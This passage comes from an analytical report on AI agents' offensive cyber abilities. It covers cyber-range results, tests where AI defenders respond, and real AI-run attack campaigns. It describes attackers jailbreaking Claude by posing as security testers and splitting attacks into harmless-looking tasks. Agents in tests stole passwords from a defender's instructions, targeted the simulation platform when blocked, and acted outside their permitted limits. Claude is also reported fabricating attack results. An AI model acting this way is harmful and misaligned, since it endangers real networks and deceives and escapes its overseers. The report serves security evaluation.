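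Finally, he argues that vendors gain from alarm. News sites and security companies spent weeks discussing PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that no criminal had used. Expel's *AI malware* describes a research paper that called WannaCry AI-powered, although the worm appeared five years before ChatGPT. Executives used that paper to justify spending on security before it disappeared from the web.

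Google has a commercial interest of this kind. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on the same day as its threat report, promotes a security product based on its Gemini models as a defence against autonomous attacks. This is a good reason to check Google's claims, but it does not make them false. Google was also selling security services in September, when its analysts reported that they had seen no fully autonomous systems in use. According to Matthews, Google acknowledged in November that the tools leave recognisable traces and that some of their exploits fail.

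### Whether Mythos was overhyped

Another of Hutchins's examples is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In one test it took over an undefended practice network in only three of ten attempts. He estimates that each success cost $8,000–42,000 and says a criminal could hire several people for that, though he acknowledges that the model was still improving as its budget grew.

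Sceptics had been questioning Anthropic's Mythos model for months. Anthropic had called it a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and had started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Critics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review looked separately at discovering flaws and at developing exploits, the code or inputs that make use of a flaw.

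For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of the trend since early 2025, by about seven months (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some critics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was no better than GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the strongest models.

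The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already searched.

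Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were more than hype. The models were much better at developing exploits, though any improvement in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. If such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

This conclusion is compatible with much of what Hutchins says, because Epoch AI assessed what a model can do, while he mostly writes about what criminals do. It doesn't settle whether AI systems can adapt to defences, since most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and the only one devoted to defence has models write detection rules. The review is most relevant to level 4, which may require both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. According to Epoch AI, AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos,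 and Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits. An agent facing an active defender would have to do both before the defender cut it off.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Can AI sustain a long attack at all? Bengio and colleagues doubted it in February 2026, and Google now reports an attack that ran from start to finish. In December, Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, described a review of 111 studies which found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. Both findings could be right if the attack that Google saw was short and simple.

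2. Does AI change course when defences respond? People who think that autonomous attacks have arrived tend to expect that it will. On the view that autonomy is the missing piece, an agent first has to become reliable enough to tell a defender's action from its own mistake. Hutchins thinks that good basic security would leave an agent with few other courses to take.

3. Has AI done so outside tests? An autonomous attack on a real victim is not enough to show this. The evidence also has to include what the defenders did and how the agent behaved afterwards.

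4. Which side responds faster? Adkins, Evron and Schneier think that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch. Hutchins thinks that ordinary software can isolate a machine faster than any language model can act, if organisations will accept the disruption. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Software makers were by then issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

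## Tests in which nobody fights back

By December 2026, AI models could carry out long attacks from start to finish without human help, at least on simulated networks that nobody was defending. The main evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds these simulated networks, called cyber ranges, then gives a model a goal and leaves it to work out the steps.

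A range also tests whether a model can combine the separate skills an attack needs. Models often fail at this, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. In both, the attacker has access to the network from the start, so neither tests breaking in from outside.

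The institute reported the first complete success in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, had averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and never completed them all. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not complete Cooling Tower, but the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office IT.

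In May, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts each are too few to rank models that perform similarly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split those successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

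The average of 22 steps also hints at why attempts failed. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If the model had faced the same risk of a fatal mistake at every step, three successes in ten would imply a risk of about 4% per step, and the failed runs would have averaged only about 12 steps. Particular hard steps may therefore have stopped the model more often than random slips did.

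A model that stops at a hard step may lack a technical skill or be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to the view that autonomy is what is missing, but the institute pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, that records of a model's progress do not show which of the two is the cause.

### How long a task a model can finish

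The institute also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In these tasks, which are narrower than the ranges, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

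In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

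Two other groups have made similar estimates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made its estimate for software engineering, a broader skill.

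| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, as calculated by the AI Security Institute | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

By May 2026 the institute was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it also solved the sixth when the institute removed the token limit. The ranges are more informative for models this strong.

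### What a larger budget buys

The token limit has a large effect on all these results. The institute keeps it low on the narrow tasks so that it can compare models over time, but allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on a range. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step and a seven-step range. It found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added five steps, going from 10 million to 100 million would add about five more.

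Each extra step therefore costs more than the last, but an attempt using 100 million tokens still cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so the institute and Irregular argued in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

An attacker can make more progress by giving a model a larger token budget, without becoming more skilled, but an active defender would make this harder. The model uses some of its tokens on reasoning that no defender can see and others on actions that leave traces in the network. If the defender cuts the attacker off after an hour, any tokens the model has not used by then won't help.

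### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, has no planted route for the attacker to find, unlike The Last Ones. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the attacker's goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

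The institute announced the results on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's record would be surprising if its true success rate were below about 74%, so it is much stronger evidence of reliability than any result from the spring.

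The newer model's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The newer model's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). These prices weaken Marcus Hutchins's argument that a criminal could hire people for the price of an AI attack.

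Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model working towards a single goal for 15 hours must also keep track of what it has learned, which Bengio and colleagues had listed in February as a weakness of AI systems.

Several features of the test made it easier than the institute intended. A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords but effectively began with a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one. Zorz adds that the institute had turned off a Windows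 protection that did not work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not necessarily get the same help from them. It kept the range disconnected from the internet, which had become an important precaution by then. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that AI systems had acted outside their permitted limits in several cybersecurity tests, including one of the institute's own.

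### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards give much less protection when a model's weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. The institute therefore tracks how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimated lag is a range because it depends on the test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute treated the result from the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it had few of them. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can finish tasks roughly 35–55% as long as those the leading model can.

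In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would improve as suddenly as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had. By December one had reached that level. The institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. The lag of open-weight models had stayed roughly the same.

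*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small corporate network, in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed Zero Energy. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks.

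Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag behind American models could still be steady, because testers compared Kimi K3 with the best models available and Kimi K3.1 Pro with one several months older. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match the current best closed models in 2027.

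### What is missing from the ranges

The AI Security Institute said its ranges in April lacked active defenders, defensive tools, and any penalty for actions that would set off alerts. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

The newer ranges have some defensive tools. Doing Life has real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, and Zero Energy has software that protects individual machines automatically. If these tools follow fixed rules, they are static defences, and an attacker may get past them by trial and error. Neither range has a security team, or an AI system in its place, that could notice the attempts, work out the intruder's goal and block other routes to it.

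Without a penalty for alerts, a model that sets off a hundred scores as well as one that sets off none. The model has no reason to avoid alerts, so its success does not show whether it could. The AI Security Institute calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better setup or a larger budget could improve them. That is true on this range, but the models' success rate could be much lower in a company whose defenders respond to the attack.

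Speed alone would help AI systems avoid detection on a defended network. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour (an invented figure), an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go unnoticed 11% of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would go unnoticed 45% of the time, about four times as often, even if the newer model were no better at adapting.

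These tests are strong evidence that the best AI models can sustain a long attack on small networks where nobody responds. The doubts that Bengio and colleagues expressed in February are now out of date, because models have since succeeded on Zero Energy. That success also removes one obstacle to adaptation, since a model that makes fewer unexplained mistakes can more easily recognise a defender's interference.

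But no run on these ranges can show more than level 1 on the four-level scale, because the higher levels require a defender who is active during the attack. The Astra models showed an impressive form of level 1, because they kept finding new approaches when earlier ones failed. They also found a route that nobody had prepared, which is a skill that level 4 requires.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the American research organisation RAND also recommends adding active defenders to such tests. In its own experiments, one model used progress that another model had made earlier on the same system. An agent might similarly exploit an incomplete clean-up after a real attack. What a model learns about an undefended range in the first hour is usually still true in the fifteenth, unless the model itself has changed something. A defender could make that knowledge out of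 date at any moment. Researchers have begun to test how models cope with this by adding defences that respond.

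## Tests in which the defences respond

When a defender blocks an AI agent in a test, the agent often tries something else, and sometimes it gets back in. The best of these recoveries reach level 2 on the four-level scale, where an attacker continues by another route after being contained. No test so far has clearly shown an agent going quiet because it thought defenders were watching (level 3), or finding a new flaw after a patch closed the old one mid-attack (level 4).

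A convincing test requires researchers to run the same attacker on the same network with and without a defender, repeat both versions often enough to allow for luck, and record what the attacker does after each defensive move. The tests of 2025 and 2026 meet some but not all of these conditions.

### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, Fudan University, China, June 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Each AI system started with only the addresses of a few exposed services and had to take over as many machines as possible within 500 steps and two hours. In each network, three to six machines lay on the attack route that the researchers had planned, and the rest were decoys or supporting services. The researchers call these post-exploitation tasks because most of the work comes after the first break-in.

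Some of the networks had honeypots, antivirus software that removed suspicious files, and machines that restarted at intervals, so an agent needed a way to get back in after a restart. In selected networks, another AI agent acted as a defender, watching for signs such as repeated failed logins and responding to them.

| AI system | Tasks completed without hints (average of three runs) | Tasks completed in at least one of three runs, without hints | Tasks completed with detailed hints (average) |
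|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

The percentages fit a total of 41 tasks, which would mean that GPT-5.5 completed an average of 13 without hints and 19 with detailed ones. With a map of the network, it completed 32.5% of the tasks, barely more than without hints. It did much better when the researchers also described the specific weaknesses.

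When antivirus software removed a file that gave an agent control of a machine, the agent could quickly regain access. But agents repeatedly touched honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed a real attack. Liu, Dai and colleagues give no counts for either behaviour, so it is unclear how often agents recovered or how many had already revealed themselves by then.

The recovery falls between levels 1 and 2. The agent lost access it already had, which is a bigger setback than a failed attempt. But antivirus software is a static defence that does not follow up by closing accounts or isolating the machine, so the agent only had to regain that access. Surviving a restart counts for less, because the machine restarts regardless of what the attacker does.

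The agents touched honeypots and left warnings, the opposite of what one would expect from an agent at level 3. This does not prove that they were incapable of caution, because nobody had asked them to be cautious. In their published example instructions, the researchers urged the agent to work aggressively, rewarded it for the number of machines it captured, and did not mention detection.

The simulated defender could have prompted behaviour at the higher levels, but the researchers do not describe how any agent responded to it. They describe one GPT-5.5 run in detail, in a network they call defended, but no defender acts in that account.

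They also did not run any network both with and without its defender. The eight networks differ in layout and weaknesses, so a low score on a defended network could have causes other than the defender. Even with that comparison, they would have needed more than three runs, because the same agent could do well on one run and badly on the next. On one machine, for example, GPT-5.5 failed in one run with a ready-made attack tool and succeeded in another by writing its own exploit.

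After taking over a company's internal wiki, the agents commonly failed to search it systematically for passwords and other useful information, and so missed the route to the next machines. A specialised hacking agent made the same mistake. This would matter a great deal against an active defender, because an intruder who has collected no spare passwords has no other account to switch to when the defender closes one.

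Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs for safety reasons, and the researchers excluded those runs from its score. The score therefore reflects how well the model attacked when it did not refuse, but an attacker using it would also have encountered refusals. All six systems date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI have since released stronger models.

### Firewalls that follow fixed rules

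Three of the 32 test environments in PACEbench, a set of hacking tests, have a web application firewall, which is a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a website. Liu, Yu and colleagues used PACEbench to test ten models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). Each model had five attempts at each defended task, with up to 150 steps per attempt.

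The published results contradict each other. The researchers write that no model passed any of the defended tasks, but their table of scores shows that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 each passed one of the three. The overall scores support the table. GPT-5.2's is published as 0.280, but it would be 0.213 if the model had passed no defended tasks. The researchers also mention seven models in their conclusion, although the table lists ten, so parts of the text may date from an earlier version.

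Even if the table is right, these firewalls are static defences, so getting past one is only level 1.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In the most informative experiment so far, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four networks, first unopposed and then against an AI defender working on the same network at the same time. The defender could read the logs, block traffic, change passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys. It ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

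Two of the networks were small research simulations, in which the attacker had an hour to collect flags, pieces of text that prove access to a machine. The other two were professional training exercises with no time limit, in which the defender had a 30-minute head start. One was modelled on a technology company and the other on a health provider and a government agency.

| Network | Defender | Duration | What the attacker captured |
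|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | None | 1 hour | 6 of 6 flags |
| | One agent on a web server | 1 hour | 4 of 6 flags |
| | One agent controlling every machine | 1 hour | None |
| Larger, 30 machines | None | 1 hour | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One agent on a single machine | 1 hour | 18–21 of 30 flags |
| | One agent controlling every machine | 1 hour | None |
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min (better of two sessions) | 11 of 13 machines |
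| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 machines |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 machines |
| Health provider and agency | None | About 48 hours over several sessions | All 15 machines, and one more |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | None |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | None |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write at one point that the attacker captured everything on the undefended 30-machine network, but their table shows it captured 20 of 30 flags.

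On the two small networks, the defenders won by preparing rather than responding. A single agent with control of all six machines secured them within about three minutes, before the attacker had got into any of them. On the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attacker by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. In a real company, this would also have prevented staff from using the servers.

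When a lone defender on the six-machine network secured one web server, the attacker got in through another with the same flaw. This resembles level 2, but the attacker would probably have tried the second server anyway, because it had used both when nobody was defending them.

#### The technology company

The company network provides better evidence. The Claude Opus 4.6 defender changed the password of every user in the network's central directory and blocked the attacker's address after thousands of failed logins. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker got into the monitoring system, read an administrator's new password, and used it to take over the directory.

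This is the clearest approach to level 2 in any of these tests. The attacker had also broken into the monitoring system when there was no defender, so part of the route was not new, but this time it used the defender's records to undo the defender's work. However, the attacker may not have had to recover from a loss. The researchers describe the password changes as proactive, and if the defender made them during its head start, the attacker never lost a password it had been using.

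The defender's effect is less clear. The researchers conclude that it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. But the attacker had copied the whole directory's password data after about four and a half hours, so most of the 12 hours came after the decisive step. One of the two undefended sessions also ended with six captured machines, in that case because several workstations had crashed.

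The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but it defended poorly. It changed no passwords, and four hours in it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker did as well as it had with no defender.

#### The health provider and the agency

On this network, the Claude Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out after 48. The attacker spent the next six hours trying several ways round the block. It wrote new tools for one of them, which got it partly past the block, but it never found a working password. It clearly changed course after containment, as level 2 requires, but its new approaches did not succeed.

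The defender may deserve less credit than the result suggests. When alias2-mini took over the defence, it put its blocking rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network, and never detected the attack. The attacker still captured nothing, because strong passwords and other existing protections kept it out. Those protections may also have helped Claude Opus 4.6.

The comparison with the undefended test also favours the defender, because the attacker needed about 48 hours to capture everything. In its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, it captured only three machines. A fair estimate of the defender's effect would require several defended and several undefended sessions, all of the same length.

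#### Attacks on the experiment itself

Some attackers found routes that the researchers had not intended. In one trial, the attacker and the defender worked from the same computer. The attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past everything the defender had done. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. Other attackers, once blocked, targeted the simulation platform or the defender's own machine until the researchers told them that these were off limits.

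The AI attacker read the defender's instructions, much as Scattered Spider eavesdrops on its victims' security staff. But the AI used what it learned to get in, rather than to avoid being noticed.

Memory remained a problem in sessions of more than eight hours. The software around the model had to condense the session history, and the agent lost passwords and redid work. Keeping notes in files reduced these losses but did not eliminate them.

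Some of the researchers work for the companies that make the agent software and the two professional exercises, and the team presents the results partly as a case for AI defenders. The study is more credible because it describes the defenders' mistakes in detail.

### Attacking while the other side patches

In an attack-and-defence contest, each team protects its own machine while attacking its opponents' identical one. A team may patch a flaw while the other team is trying to exploit it, so these contests are a natural place to look for level 4.

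Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each. Both teams had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Across the 46 team results, the percentages work out as follows:

- 25 teams patched at least one flaw.
- 13 teams broke into their opponents' machine.
- 11 teams patched a flaw and kept their own services fully available.
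- 7 teams did both and also kept intruders out.

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only if a patch counted as a success even when services went down. Twelve matches were draws. Of the other 11, three were decided by captured flags and eight by which team had kept its services running.

The contest hardly tests whether an attacker can replan. Balassone and colleagues measured whether a team got in and whether it patched, but not what an attacker did when it met a new patch, and 15 minutes leaves little time to find a second flaw. Nobody can repeat the matches with newer models on the same service because, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it has since closed. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes ten more challenges of this kind, with points for capturing flags and for keeping services running.

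Liu, Yu and colleagues came closer to level 4 by having an attacking agent and a patching agent take turns. The attacker looks for a flaw and reports it, the patcher uses the report to repair the software, and the attacker tries again. By the third round the patchers had secured 80% of the test cases, and by the fifth 90%, without breaking the services they were protecting. When agents worked together on the repairs instead, up to 60% of cases ended with a broken service.

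By the fifth round, attackers were still succeeding in about one case in ten. Some of those successes may have come from faulty patches rather than newly found flaws. The test also differs from a real intrusion in ways that help both sides. The attacker does not have to hurry, because no patch arrives during its turn, and the patcher gets the flaw's exact location from the attacker's report.

Models can find new flaws when nobody is patching. A separate part of AgentCyberRange covers 110 flaws in 15 web applications. GPT-5.5 found only 16.1% of them on average, but it also discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI.

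### Staying unnoticed

Unlike the Fudan researchers, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it was still noisy. On the network of the health provider and the agency, the monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts, more than two a second, in the 32 minutes before the defender noticed the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a realistic attacker.

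More capable models are not necessarily better at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model scored 52% on tasks that test evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy range therefore came with almost no gain in evasion.

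Whether anyone notices an agent also depends on the defender's tools. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and attacked a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did, while a more advanced one detected some of their activity, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

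The institute does not report that anyone tried to stop the agents, so the exercise tested detection rather than adaptation. The results suggest that an agent could do well against many organisations without level 3, since a noisy intruder does not need to become stealthier if it sets off no alarms.

### Why adaptive attackers are hard to test

Researchers who want to measure a defence usually keep the attacker the same. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose changes to a network's defences and ran the same scripted attack before and after each change. With their best system, 46.7% of the changes hindered the attack and left the network's ordinary connections working. The researchers excluded attackers that replan so that they could tell the effect of a defence from a change in the attacker's behaviour.

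Researchers testing adaptation have to give up this control and compensate by doing many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attacks on an undefended network and a quarter of its attacks on a defended one. They would need about 58 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A median GPT-6.2 Astra attempt on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, the attacker's side of all 116 runs would cost just under $20,000, which a government institute or a large AI company could easily afford.

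Tests are easier to repeat in simulation. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) describes a simulation called CAGE 4, in which defenders restore machines, isolate networks and plant decoys over 500 steps, and the attacker has to adapt to these changes. However, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that agents in such simulations choose from a limited set of abstract actions, and that skill in them does not carry over to real networks.

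Tests need to set the defender's behaviour as carefully as the attacker's, because an attacker that fails against defenders who may shut down the whole company could still succeed against defenders who have to keep it running. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders against two types of attacker. The defender with the best average score did well largely because it acted more conservatively than the others, which reduced the penalties for its own defensive actions. The agents that made all 30 machines unreachable would have done badly under such a scoring system.

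AI companies' own assessments have mostly concentrated on other abilities. When Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was much better at cyber tasks than Claude Opus 5, it highlighted tests of finding and exploiting flaws. A model can qualify for OpenAI's highest risk category by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. But "hardened" describes how well a target is protected, so a model could meet this condition without facing a defender who responds. The term is also used loosely. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, although it had mastered Zero Energy, which press reports also called hardened.

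In April 2026 the AI Security Institute announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, software that watches individual machines, and real-time incident response. No results from a range where defenders respond to the intruder appear to be public yet, so it is unclear how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 would handle such a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in their experiments. That model never completed The Last Ones, a range that several later models have finished. A newer attacker would probably get further against the same defenders, but the defenders could use newer models too.

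## Real operations: what AI-run attacks did when they met resistance

Criminals and governments have used AI agents to attack real organisations since at least 2025, and in several operations the agents corrected their own failed attempts without help. But no public account of these operations clearly shows an agent changing its approach in response to a defender's actions. Few of the accounts describe a defender doing anything during the attack.

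| Operation | What people decided | What defenders did during the attack | Level of adaptation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Targets, when to exploit flaws, use of stolen passwords, which data to take | Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts; no reported action by victims | Level 1 at most |
| Malware that rewrites itself, 2025 | The malware's design and instructions | None reported | None |
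| Credential theft in under six hours, 2026 | The agents' instructions | None reported | Level 1 |
| Database extortion, 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Level 1 |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, 2026 | Not described | None reported | None |

### An espionage campaign with people at key decisions

The fullest account of a state operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

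The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Software around the model divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, then tracked progress and combined the results. Claude surveyed networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes, which let the attackers resume an intrusion after a break without reconstructing what had happened.

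Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved three later steps: moving from surveying a network to exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to go further into the network, and making the final selection of data to take. In one example break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If every stage were like that, one person could run 25 to 30 intrusions at once. Anthropic's overall estimate that people contributed 10–20% of the effort implies only five to ten intrusions per person. Setting up the campaign and checking Claude's results may account for much of the difference.

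The approvals would also have slowed any adaptation. If a victim had closed a stolen account, Claude might already have had other passwords, but it would have needed a person's permission to use them.

Anthropic describes only its own defensive actions. Over ten days it investigated the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified victims where appropriate. It doesn't report how the attackers reacted, or whether any victim noticed the intrusion in time to respond. Closing an attacker's AI account is an unusual kind of containment because it removes the agent rather than blocking one of its routes through the network. Any recovery by the attackers therefore depends on people or on software they prepared in advance.

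#### Passwords that did not work

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

Making up passwords also hinders an agent's ability to adapt, because when one fails, the agent may mistake the failure for a defender's action. A person can prevent this mistake by checking the password first, but the campaign then depends on that person's time.

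Anthropic's remark describes the models of autumn 2025. Later models have completed much longer attacks on undefended ranges without anyone checking their work, so fabrication is probably a smaller obstacle now. But the database extortion case shows that it still occurred in real attacks as of the summer of 2026.

### Malware that consults a model while running

In the same month, Google reported that attackers had begun to use malware that could "dynamically alter behavior mid-execution" with the help of AI. The examples are less impressive than the real-time adaptation this description suggests.

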